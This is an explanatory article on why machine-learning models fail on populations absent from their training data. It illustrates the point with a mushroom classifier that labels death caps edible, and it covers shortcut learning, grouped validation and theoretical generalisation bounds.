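# Out-of-distribution generalisation to unseen populations: why a model cannot be trusted on variation absent from its training data

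## What an unseen population is and how a model fails on one

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on cases from a different source than its training examples. Such a model is a rule that a program fits to examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the names of the animals in them or scans with a radiologist's diagnosis. People often apply the rule to kinds of cases that the examples did not include, such as a species from another continent, another hospital's patients, or children when all the examples came from adults. Accuracy sometimes holds up on these cases and sometimes falls sharply, and ordinary testing does not show which will happen.

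The statistician Thomas Lumley gives an example in *Recognising when you don't know* (2019), where a model sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous from written descriptions. The data are a standard teaching set, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), which has 8,124 descriptions of hypothetical specimens from 23 species in two genera, *Agaricus* and *Lepiota*. The descriptions are based on a North American field guide, and the "poisonous" label also includes species of unknown edibility. Lumley fitted a classifier with XGBoost, a program that builds models out of decision trees, and two trees were enough to reduce the error to 2.2%.

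Lumley then tried the classifier on other well-known mushrooms. It correctly labelled the cultivated mushroom and the field mushroom, both *Agaricus*, as edible. It also correctly labelled the fly agaric, the red one with white spots, as inedible, although the data contain no mushrooms from its genus, *Amanita*. But it labelled as edible many examples of the death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, which causes most of the world's fatal mushroom poisonings.

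XGBoost's tutorial shows how two small trees can do this. It fits two trees to the same data, reaches the same 2.2% and prints the trees, though Lumley's may differ in detail. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. The program adds the two numbers to get a total $z$, converts it into a probability of "poisonous", $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and labels the mushroom poisonous if the result exceeds 0.5. The tests check for only four features: no odour, green spores, a club-shaped stalk base and a "rooted" stalk base. An odourless mushroom with none of the other three features gets −1.94 from one tree and −0.97 from the other, for a probability of 0.05. An otherwise identical mushroom with any odour gets 1.71 and 0.78, for a probability of 0.92.

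A young death cap has a faint smell, white spores and a stalk that stands in a sac-like cup. Anyone who records the smell as "none" gets a score of 0.05, which means "edible". Older specimens smell sickly-sweet and would be classed as poisonous, which may be why Lumley found many errors rather than a uniform failure. The rule works well for the field guide's two genera, since 3,408 of the 3,528 odourless records in Schlimmer's *mushroom* file are edible. An even shorter rule in OpenML's *Mushroom Database* (1987) calls a mushroom poisonous unless it smells of almond, anise or nothing. It is right for 98.52% of the records, but *Amanita*, the death cap's genus, does not follow it.

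### Populations, distributions and support

The training population is the set of people, species, sites or other cases that supplied the training data. In this example, that is 23 species from two genera. The target population is everything the model will be used on, which for a forager means every mushroom that grows in the wood. An unseen population, such as *Amanita* in this example, is a class, subpopulation, species or site in the target population with no examples in the training data.

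A distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability that an input $x$ and its correct label $y$ occur together. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce. Cases are out-of-distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not they fall within the training distribution's support.

The death cap's most telling features are absent from the training data. They are the cup at its base and the universal veil, a skin that encloses the young mushroom. The description form has an entry for each, but Schlimmer's counts show no mushrooms, edible or poisonous, with either. No fitting procedure can learn anything from an entry that never varies, so the trees give the same output whether or not a forager digs up the cup and records it. Some of the death cap's other features are in the data but are misleading. Its green cap, for example, matches 16 records, all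 of them edible.

Interpolation means predicting for inputs that lie among the training examples, and extrapolation means predicting beyond them. The difference is clear with one measured quantity. A growth curve fitted to children aged two to ten interpolates at six and extrapolates at thirty. The difference is less clear with 22 attributes. The mushroom form allows more than $10^{15}$ combinations of entries, but there are only 8,124 records, so even a harmless new *Agaricus* will often be a new combination. Lumley likewise points out that in a high-dimensional problem almost any new case is far from the training data, so if we trusted the model only near its training examples, we could trust few of its predictions.

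### Three ways for a population to be missing

It matters a good deal whether the model has a correct answer to give.

A model cannot correctly name a class that is missing from its possible outputs. If an identification app has no entry for the death cap, any name it gives that mushroom will be wrong. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, observes that someone must reconfigure the model to handle new output classes, because they change the structure of the outputs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls the arrival of new categories semantic shift.

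A missing subpopulation belongs to a class that the model does have. Lumley's death caps are an example, since the model could output "poisonous", which was the correct label. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) ask in *BREEDS* whether a model can recognise Dalmatians as dogs when the only dogs in its training data were poodles and terriers.

A domain is one distribution among several, such as the patients and scanners of one hospital. A new domain may be another site or another species. For a program that outlines livers in human scans, a veterinary clinic is a new domain. The inputs under every label change, but the labels keep their meaning, which is called covariate shift. External validation is testing a finished model on a site or group that had no part in building it.

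These boundaries depend on the labels as much as on the data. If the training data contains no death caps, they are a missing subpopulation for a classifier that labels mushrooms edible or poisonous, but a missing class for an app that names species. Rohlfs acknowledges that usage in the literature also varies.

*Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes attributes that are rare in the training data from those that are "totally missing", and the mushroom data contain both. Only 72 of the 8,124 records have green spores, less than 1%, and all 72 are poisonous. Those records were enough for the tutorial's first tree to give green spores their own branch, but it has no branch for the cup, which has no records. Developers can give an underrepresented population more weight in training and use its few examples to roughly estimate the model's error on it. They can do neither for an unseen population,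 because they have no examples of it.

### Forced choices and confidence scores

A standard classifier works under what *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls the closed-set assumption: the classes are known in advance and match those in training. The arithmetic enforces it. With several classes, the model computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and usually converts the scores into

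$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A classifier's softmax probabilities sum to one over the classes it was trained on, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". For example, if a model trained only on cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph of a goat raw scores of 1, 2 and 5 for those classes, it labels the goat a horse with a probability of 0.94.

That 0.94 is a confidence score, which at best estimates how often the answer is right among similar cases from the training population. It does not measure whether the case resembles that population, and a stricter threshold does not fix this. In the tutorial's trees, an odourless death cap gets the same score, 0.05, as at least three-quarters of the edible records, so any cut-off that sent the death cap to an expert would send all of those too. Lumley notes that there is no simple way to train XGBoost to return "Don't Know".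 Classifying known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones is a separate task called open-set recognition. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) groups it with several related kinds of detection for unfamiliar inputs.

### Measures of performance

Suppose that a model screens 1,000 people for a disease, with these invented results:

| | Model output: ill | Model output: healthy | Total |
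|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, or (80 + 810)/1,000 = 89%. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags, or 80/100 = 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, or 810/900 = 90%. Accuracy alone can mislead when one group is small. Here, a model that called everybody healthy would have an accuracy of 90%, higher than the real model's 89%, but a sensitivity of zero.

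All three depend on the threshold that turns a score into a label, but the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two ill people score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ill person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A model can keep its AUC in a new hospital and still lose sensitivity if everyone's scores are lower there and more ill people fall below a fixed threshold.

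The Dice score applies to models that outline something in an image, such as a tumour. It is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. If the table counted pixels, with "ill" meaning tumour, the model's outline would cover 170 pixels, the expert's would cover 100, and they would share 80. The Dice score would then be 160/270, or 0.59.

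### Why a random test split misses the problem

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data, fit the model to the rest and report its performance on the part they set aside. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples. XGBoost's tutorial sets aside 1,611 of the mushroom records and reports an error rate of 2.17% on them, almost the same as the 2.23% on the training records.

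But random splitting makes the two parts alike by construction. Let $w$ be the share of the target population that is unseen, and let $e_s$ and $e_u$ be the error rates on familiar and unseen kinds. The error in use is then

$$e = (1-w)\,e_s + w\,e_u,$$

and the random test estimates $e_s$ alone. If a tenth of a forager's finds were *Amanita*, and the classifier kept its 2.17% on everything else, the overall error could lie anywhere between 2% and 12%. Ten times as many test records from the same field guide would not narrow that range.

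Better data of the same design have the same limit. *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks* (Wagner, Heider and Hattab, 2021) criticises the 1987 set as unrepresentative and a poor teaching example, and replaces it with simulated records of 173 species from 23 families, including *Amanita*'s. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified them perfectly in cross-validation (repeated testing on one part of the data after training on the others). The wider training population is a real improvement, but each species has 353 records, and splitting the data by record puts some from the same species in both the training and test sets. The perfect score is therefore evidence only about those 173 species.

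The remedy is to hold out whole groups, which can lower measured performance considerably. In *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (2026), a study of tree-species recognition from laser scans, accuracy was 93.6% on a random split and 81.5% when the test forests contributed nothing to training. Part of that gap could come from having fewer examples of some species once a forest is removed, but accuracy still dropped 9.2 points among species with at least 800 training patches left. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reports similar gaps in constructed examples. Scores fell from 93.0% with medical centres mixed to 76.7% with each centre held out in turn, and from 95.0% to 81.5% when both eyes of a patient had to stay on the same side of the split. For wildlife records, which cluster in space, *Implicit neural representations as a coordinate-based framework for continuous environmental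 field reconstruction* (2026) holds out map blocks of five degrees by five and treats random-split scores as mainly a measure of interpolation within the clusters.

A grouped split is only as good as the choice of groups. Holding out forests tests for new forests, not for new species.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates one with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fit the training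 pictures equally well, since the moons were also smaller, so a random test split cannot show which of the three the network uses.

The same thing happens by accident in real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

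*When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examines models that detect Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. The researchers used a grouped split, normally a careful way to test, so no participant appeared in both training and test data. But 98 of the 133 diagnostic labels came from sites that had contributed only patients or only healthy people, and the walking measurements also revealed the site, so a model could use the site to predict the diagnosis. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses within each site, only the 35 labels from the one mixed site could change, and most of the apparent performance remained. Within the mixed site, the AUC was 0.668, with an uncertainty range that included chance.

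Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, reduces the mechanism to three equations:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1,\qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_2,\qquad X_2 = \beta Y + \varepsilon_3.$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The $\varepsilon$ terms are independent normal noise with variance 1, and $\beta$ differs between domains. Suppose the training data come from two domains, one with $\beta = 10$ and the other with $\beta = 20$. In both, $X_2$ is the better predictor. A least-squares fit on $X_2$ alone predicts $Y$ as roughly $0.06X_2$, with a mean squared error of about 0.2, while predicting with $X_1$ gives an error of 1. In a domain where $\beta = -200$, the error of the $X_2$ rule rises to about 337, while the error of the $X_1$ rule is still 1.

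Normally distributed noise can take any value, so every input in the new domain could also have occurred in training. The prediction still failed because the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ had changed. Arjovsky describes methods that average over the training domains as interpolating between them. To extrapolate, a method would have to discard $X_2$ because $\beta$ changed from 10 to 20. This assumes that relations that varied across the training domains will vary again and that those that held steady will continue to hold. Arjovsky writes that the problem is unsolvable without some assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

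## What can be proved about a population that was never sampled

Arjovsky's remark that the problem is unsolvable without an assumption can be proved in a few lines using the mushroom records. Any rule that fits the records can be turned into two versions. Version $f$ labels every mushroom with a cup at its base poisonous, version $g$ labels every such mushroom edible, and the two agree on all other mushrooms. No mushroom in the records has a cup, so a training procedure gets the same data and returns the same model $h$ whether $f$ or $g$ is true.

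Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which $f$ and $g$ differ. There are only two labels, so on every input in $A$ the model agrees with exactly one of them. In the target population $T$, this means

$$\Pr_T[h \neq f,\ x \in A] + \Pr_T[h \neq g,\ x \in A] = \Pr_T[A].$$

Suppose a tenth of a forager's finds have cups. Whatever the model is, its errors on those finds under $f$ and under $g$ add up to 10% of all finds. It therefore mislabels half of the mushrooms with cups on average across the two versions, and at least half under at least one of them. Choosing labels at random does not help, because the sum is 10% however the random choices turn out. With more than two labels, the model can be wrong under both versions at once, so the sum can be more than 10% but not less. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls this result support mismatch impossibility.

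The figure of one half comes from giving $f$ and $g$ equal weight. A mycologist would instead bet on "poisonous", but for reasons that are not in the records. Without such knowledge, the worst-case error is 100%. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that if nothing restricts the new domains, one of them has labels that are the reverse of whatever the model outputs. A model that could decline to answer would not have to choose, but there are also impossibility results for learning when to decline.

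Unseen inputs can be new combinations of features that are all in the training data. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes images of digits in which every 0 in the training data has a red background and every 1 a blue one, while the unseen domains swap the colours. Nobody can tell from the training data whether the task is to tell apart digits or colours.

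A guarantee for a new population has to rule out either $f$ or $g$ by assumption. The known guarantees differ in how they do this and in the drawbacks of the assumption.

### The domain adaptation bound

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of rules that training can choose from, which learning theorists call a hypothesis class. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for the error of a rule in the training population, or "source", and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its error in the target population. For every rule in $\mathcal H$,

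$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{div}_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) \;+\; \lambda .$$

The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is what an ordinary random test split estimates.

Two rules in $\mathcal H$ may disagree more often in one population than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest gap between their rates of disagreement in the training and target populations, taken over all pairs of rules, so the factor of one half leaves the gap itself.

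The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors in the two populations that any single rule in $\mathcal H$ achieves. It is large when no rule in $\mathcal H$ has low error in both.

The proof compares $h$ with that best joint rule, $h^*$. In the target population, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \Pr_T[h \neq h^*]$. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate in the target population exceeds that in the training population by at most $\tfrac12\mathrm{div}$. In the training population, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with $\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

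The functions $f$ and $g$ never disagree in the field guide's records but disagree on 10% of the forager's finds, so if $\mathcal H$ contains both, half the divergence is at least 0.10. The tutorial model's test error is 2.17%, so the bound on its error for the forager's finds is at least about 12%, even if $\lambda$ is zero. In a wood where every mushroom had a cup, half the divergence would be 1 and the bound would rule out no error rate.

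Two of the three terms need data from the target population. To estimate the divergence, developers need target inputs but not their labels. Ben-David and colleagues mark each training input 0 and each target input 1, then fit a classifier to tell them apart. The lower the classifier's error, the further apart the populations are. The term $\lambda$ includes the target error of the best joint rule, which nobody can compute without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small. A hospital that has scans from a new group of patients but no diagnoses can therefore estimate the divergence but not $\lambda$. If it has no scans from the group, it can estimate neither.

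Even with target inputs, the estimate is expensive. The version of the bound for finite samples adds an allowance that depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the hypothesis class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Take rules of the form "positive if the measurement is above $c$". They can label a single patient either way, but of two patients they can never call the lower one positive and the higher one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each population and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the allowance is

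$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 inputs from each population, that comes to 0.57, which is more than the error rate of a coin toss. Reducing it to 0.07 takes about a million inputs from each. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far higher than 10, so the bound is more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for certifying a particular model.

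Even under covariate shift, where the labels keep their meaning, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are both necessary. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects the theorems that show this. If the divergence is small but no single classifier does well on both populations, a learner can still end up, with high probability, with an error above one half. This limits a popular family of methods, which transform the inputs until the two populations look alike. They can reduce the divergence, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such alignment does not make the target error small if the best shared classifier is bad.

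### Overlapping support

Ben-David's bound holds for any two populations. Another approach is to assume more about how inputs and labels arise, and then work out whether the assumption is enough to guarantee generalisation to a new domain. Ahuja and colleagues suppose that every input is a mixture of two kinds of features. Stable features, such as an animal's shape, determine the label in the same way in every domain. Unstable features, such as the background of the photograph, are shortcuts and can change arbitrarily in a new domain. Their aim is to find a rule that does as well as possible in the worst domain, including domains that no one has seen.

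Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and others, looks for features on which the same predictor is best in all the training domains. When the task is to predict a number with a linear formula, the method succeeds if there are more than twice as many training domains as input dimensions and those domains differ enough from one another. It then works however far the stable features of a new case lie outside the training range.

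The guarantee does not hold for classification, as an invented example with two stable features shows. Suppose the true value is $z_1$, a rival theory says it is $z_1 + z_2$, and in the training data $z_1$ is always 1 or −1 while $z_2$ stays between −0.1 and 0.1. If the task is to predict the value itself, the two theories differ by up to 0.1 on the training cases, so enough data will distinguish them, and a linear formula determined on one small region is determined everywhere. If the label records only whether the value is positive, both theories give every training case the same label. But for a new case with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -3$, the label is positive under the first theory and negative under the second, and the training data cannot determine which is right, as with $f$ and $g$.

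Ahuja and colleagues prove this in general. If the stable features of the training cases stay within a bounded region and never fall on the true boundary between the classes, then every deterministic algorithm will have more error in some possible new domain than random noise in the labels makes unavoidable. They avoid this result by adding the assumption of support overlap, which requires every value of the stable features that occurs in a new domain to occur in some training domain too. The distribution may still change, so large tumours may be rare in the training data and common in the new hospital, but the training data must include some.

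Even when the stable features overlap, a model may still rely on the unstable ones. In an example that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, a stable feature and an unstable one both take the values 0 and 1. The label equals the stable feature, and the unstable one is an imperfect copy of it. The rule "positive if the stable feature plus 0.9 times the unstable one is at least 0.95" is correct for all four combinations. It therefore makes no errors in any training domain, however many the developers add, and invariant risk minimisation does not exclude it. But in a new domain where the unstable feature takes the value −1, the rule gives a positive case a score of 0.1 and misclassifies it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, given suitable overlap, developers can avoid this failure by choosing, among the rules that fit the training data, the one that retains the least information about the input.

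Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that requiring the supports to overlap is a stronger assumption than necessary. In the example with $z_1$ and $z_2$, any straight boundary through the origin that fits the training cases also labels the point (3, 0) positive and (−3, 0) negative, though both points lie well outside the training support. A population concentrated around those points would be safe, but one around (1, −3) would not. Deng and Jia replace overlap with the weaker condition that every classifier that is best on the stable features in training is also best on them in the new domain. Their method has a guarantee under this condition and can work with a single training domain, but it needs counterfactual inference, which means working out how things would have been if some feature had been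 different.

Harm comes when the rules that fit the training data disagree about new cases, and some cases far outside the training data's support cause no disagreement. Requiring all those rules to be right about the new population is therefore a weaker condition than requiring the population to lie within the support. It is no easier to check in practice, because anyone who could confirm it would already have the population's labels.

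Ye and colleagues make a different kind of assumption. They measure how much a feature's distribution within each class varies across the seen domains, and assume a limit, called an expansion function, on how much larger that variation can be once the unseen domains are included. The limit must be zero when the measured variation is zero, so a feature that helps to predict the label and never varied in training is assumed never to vary. The coloured digits violate this assumption, because colour was perfectly stable in training and then reversed. When the assumption holds, Ye and colleagues bound the extra error in the worst new domain, and the bound shrinks towards zero as the features the model uses become more stable across the seen domains.

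Developers have little way to check whether such assumptions hold for them. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) sort the conditions in this literature into necessary and sufficient ones. They assume unlimited data from each training domain and training domains that together cover every value of the features that cause the label. A rule must at least be optimal in all the training domains. A guarantee also requires a further condition, for instance a representation that keeps only the causal features, or training domains so diverse that every combination of causal and unstable features occurs somewhere. Developers have the data to check whether a rule is optimal in the training domains, but Vuong and colleagues conclude that the further conditions cannot be verified with a limited number of training domains, and that methods aimed at them only make success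 more likely.

### Populations drawn at random

The overlap results require success in every possible new domain. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) relax this requirement slightly, which lets them prove a good deal more. They consider a family of domains, such as all the hospitals in a country, and a process that draws hospitals from it at random. The learner gets data from $n$ hospitals drawn this way and must produce one rule that, with no further training, has error of at most a threshold $\tau$ in most of the hospitals the same process might draw next.

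They assume that $\mathcal H$ contains a universal rule, one whose error is reasonably low in every hospital, such as 0.3 or less. This rule need not be the best in any hospital, and they assume nothing about how the hospitals resemble one another.

The learner picks the rule whose worst error over the $n$ hospitals is lowest. Ordinary training, which pools all the patients and minimises the average error, can pick a rule that does badly in some hospitals. Suppose one rule has an error of 30% in every hospital, and another has an error of zero in half of them and 50% in the rest. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it is no better than a coin toss in half of the hospitals.

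How large $n$ must be depends on the domain shattering dimension, which Dwork and colleagues introduce. With the threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$ fixed, the rules in $\mathcal H$ shatter a set of domains if, for every subset, some rule has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ on each domain in the subset and above $\tau$ on each of the others. The dimension, $G$, is the size of the largest set that $\mathcal H$ shatters.

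With $\tau = 0.30$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, shattering two hospitals takes four rules: one with an error below 25% in both, one above 30% in both, one below 25% in the first and above 30% in the second, and one the other way round. If no rule can do well in the first hospital and badly in the second, the pair cannot be shattered, and data from the first hospital carries information about the second. So $G$ is the largest number of hospitals in which rules can succeed or fail in every combination. If no rule's error differs by more than 5 points between any two hospitals, $G$ is at most 1, however complicated the rules are.

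Suppose that the universal rule beats $\tau$ by somewhat more than the margin, and that the learner has enough patients from each sampled hospital to estimate errors there accurately. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of hospitals, the chosen rule $\hat h$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{\text{new domain } D}\big[\mathrm{err}_D(\hat h) > \tau\big] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{G\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

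where the $O$ hides a constant factor that the theorem does not specify.

The proof treats each hospital as a single data point. A rule "passes" a hospital if its error there is below $\tau-\alpha$ and "fails" it if its error is above $\tau$. In between, the outcome is undefined. The chosen rule passes all $n$ sampled hospitals. If a fixed rule fails 5% of all hospitals, the probability that 100 random hospitals include none of its failures is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. This would complete the proof if $\mathcal H had only a few rules, but $\mathcal H$ may have infinitely many, and $G$ limits how many of them behave differently on a sample of hospitals.

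With the unknown constant set to 1, $G = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound exceeds 1 for 50 hospitals, so it gives no guarantee. It falls to 0.24 for 1,000 hospitals and 0.04 for 10,000. The true constant could be quite different, so these figures show only how the bound shrinks. A lower bound in the same paper, of order $(G + \log(1/\delta))/n$, shows that no method can do much better in general, apart from the squared logarithm. However, its proof adds a few artificial domains to the family and uses a slightly stricter error threshold.

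Dwork and colleagues also prove that $G$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, and that some classes reach this bound. Any class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, with a finite VC dimension, is therefore also learnable across randomly drawn domains. $G$ can be far smaller than $d$ when the domains resemble each other, but it is generally difficult to compute, so developers of a real diagnostic model could not use it to work out how many hospitals to recruit.

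The guarantee is limited in two ways for an unseen population. It covers most new domains, weighted by how likely the process is to draw them, so a small clinic or a rare species can fall entirely within the share that isn't covered. It also requires the training domains to come from the same random process as the new ones, but hospitals that contribute training data are often large and well funded, and they weren't chosen at random.

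### Populations chosen by an adversary

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the random draw. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool that learns from data-rich research hospitals and serves a rural population with no data of its own. An adversary may choose both the $k$ training hospitals and the new population, with no limit on how different they are. They assume only that some rule in the class has an error rate of at most $\alpha$ in every training hospital, and that rule need not work in the new population. (This $\alpha$ is not the margin of the earlier paper.)

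No learner can promise a low error under these terms. If all the training hospitals are identical and the rural clinic is quite different, they offer little reason to expect anything about it. The guarantee is therefore a comparison. Choose a tolerance $\beta$ somewhat above $\alpha$, and discard every rule whose error exceeds $\beta$ in any training hospital. The rules that remain, $\mathcal F(\beta)$, form the strict benchmark. The learner's rule $\hat f$ has to do almost as well as the worst of them, for every possible new population $D'$:

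$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(\hat f) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal F(\beta)} \mathrm{err}_{D'}(f) + \varepsilon .$$

The evidence supports no stronger guarantee than competing with the worst survivor, because all the survivors did acceptably in every training hospital and the data give no reason to prefer one over another somewhere else. The guarantee is strong if all the survivors work at the clinic, but it is vacuous if $f$ and $g$ are both survivors and the clinic is full of cases on which they differ, because the right-hand side is then large.

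Meeting the strict benchmark is expensive. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labelled patients needed across all the hospitals is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\, k\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big),$$

which grows as $dk$. The artificial problem behind the lower bound explains the factor $k$. There is one good rule, with an error of $\alpha$ in every hospital. The other candidates come in $k$ groups, one for each hospital. A rule in the group for hospital 7 has an error just above $\beta$ in hospital 7 and is as good as the best rule everywhere else. At the rural clinic, the good rule makes no mistakes and every other candidate is wrong half the time. The learner has to find the good rule, and it can only expose the group for hospital 7 with patients from hospital 7. So it must collect a full-sized sample in every hospital. If it only had to do well in the $k$ hospitals it can see,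 earlier work shows that a number of patients growing as $k + d$ would be enough.

The relaxed benchmark keeps every rule that exceeds the tolerance in no more than a share $\gamma$ of the hospitals. The cost drops to

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big),$$

and $k$ has gone. The learner now only has to discard rules that fail in more than a share $\gamma$ of the hospitals, and by picking hospitals at random it will come across such a failure about once in every $1/\gamma$ attempts. It does not have to visit them all.

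For example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.2$, $d = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first factor is $0.2/0.01 = 20$ and the bracket is about 103. The table gives the total number of labelled patients, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, so only comparisons between entries are meaningful.

| Training hospitals | Strict benchmark | Failures allowed in 1% of hospitals | Failures allowed in 10% of hospitals |
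|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 206,000 | 206,000 | 20,600 |
| 1,000 | 2,060,000 | 206,000 | 20,600 |

The usual summary, that the number of samples needed falls from order $dk$ to order $d$, treats $\gamma$ as a constant. With 100 hospitals, letting a rule fail in one of them does not reduce that number at this level of precision. The number falls when there are many hospitals or when the rule is allowed to fail in a sizeable share of them.

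Relaxing the benchmark reduces the data needed because it weakens the guarantee. The relaxed benchmark is a larger set of rules, so its worst member can be worse. In the artificial problem above, every candidate fails in only one hospital, so the relaxed benchmark includes all of them again, even those that are wrong half the time at the clinic. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu describe the relaxation as a form of optimism, suited to cases where some of the training hospitals may be anomalous.

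When the hospitals do come from a random process, the relaxed benchmark improves on the 2025 result because the total number of labelled patients no longer has to grow with the number of hospitals. The number of hospitals must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the share of new hospitals where the rule may fail increases by $\gamma$.

In the worst case, collecting a few labelled cases at the clinic does not reduce the data needed from the training hospitals, up to a constant factor. This holds until the clinic's labelled sample reaches the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, which is enough to train a model without the hospitals. For the values above and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 10,300 patients, again ignoring constants.

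The reason is that each patient provides little information. In the hard cases, diagnoses at the clinic are noisy and the right rule outperforms the other candidates by only about $\varepsilon$, a difference that takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ patients to detect. A sample well below that size leaves too many candidates, which then have to be ruled out using data from the hospitals. If the right rule makes no errors at the clinic, the critical size falls to order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, about 1,030 patients here, but the result below that size is the same.

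Small local samples can still help in practice. Ben-David and colleagues studied training that minimises a weighted average of the errors on the source and target populations. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of non-adversarial texts, intermediate weights did better than using the source data alone, the target data alone, or counting every example equally.

### No free lunch for new populations

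Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that simplicity alone does not make a set of rules safe under every division into seen and unseen cases. To remove all statistical difficulty, they give the learner the correct label of every input in the training part, with no noise or sampling, and ask whether those labels determine the labels of the remaining inputs. A typical case is a model that has seen all sums of five-digit numbers and has to add six-digit ones.

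The inputs become available in some order, such as by length, by difficulty or one population after another. If the order is fixed and the set of rules is finite, then after some finite number of steps the labels identify the true rule, whichever it is. But if someone else may choose the order, no training size is large enough to guarantee this for a set of more than two rules on infinitely many inputs. For any size $M$, there is a choice of $M$ training inputs from which no learner can recover every rule in the set.

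The proof needs only three of the rules. There are two labels, so at least two of the three rules must agree on any input. Each pair of rules has a set of inputs on which it agrees, and every input belongs to at least one of these three sets. There are infinitely many inputs, so at least one of the sets is infinite. If all $M$ training inputs come from that set, two different rules fit the training data perfectly. The learner's output can match at most one of them, so it is wrong if the other is true.

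Accepting a small error instead of demanding the exact rule does not help if the evaluation gives every input some probability, and neither does sampling randomly from a broad source. Yang and colleagues construct a training distribution that can produce infinitely many different inputs but still misses inputs needed to tell the rules apart. For every learner and every sample size, there is then a rule in the set for which the learner's error exceeds a fixed level with probability at least one half. The guarantee returns if the training distribution gives every input some probability and the set of rules is finite.

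A guarantee therefore applies to a type of model only for a particular division into seen and unseen data. A proof that a network generalises from short inputs to longer ones does not show that it generalises from easy theorems to hard ones. Similarly, a guarantee for new hospitals sampled in the same way as the old ones does not cover a new age group.

All of these impossibility proofs work by constructing a bad case. Yang and colleagues choose training inputs on which two rules give the same outputs, and Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu give each hospital its own group of misleading rules. Such a construction can prove that an assumption is necessary, but only measurements on actual populations can show how often such cases occur. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu themselves start from the belief that human populations are not all so different from one another. The theorems are also consistent with Lumley's classifier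 failing on every species of *Amanita*, yet it labelled the fly agaric correctly.

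## Estimating how much of a population a sample has missed

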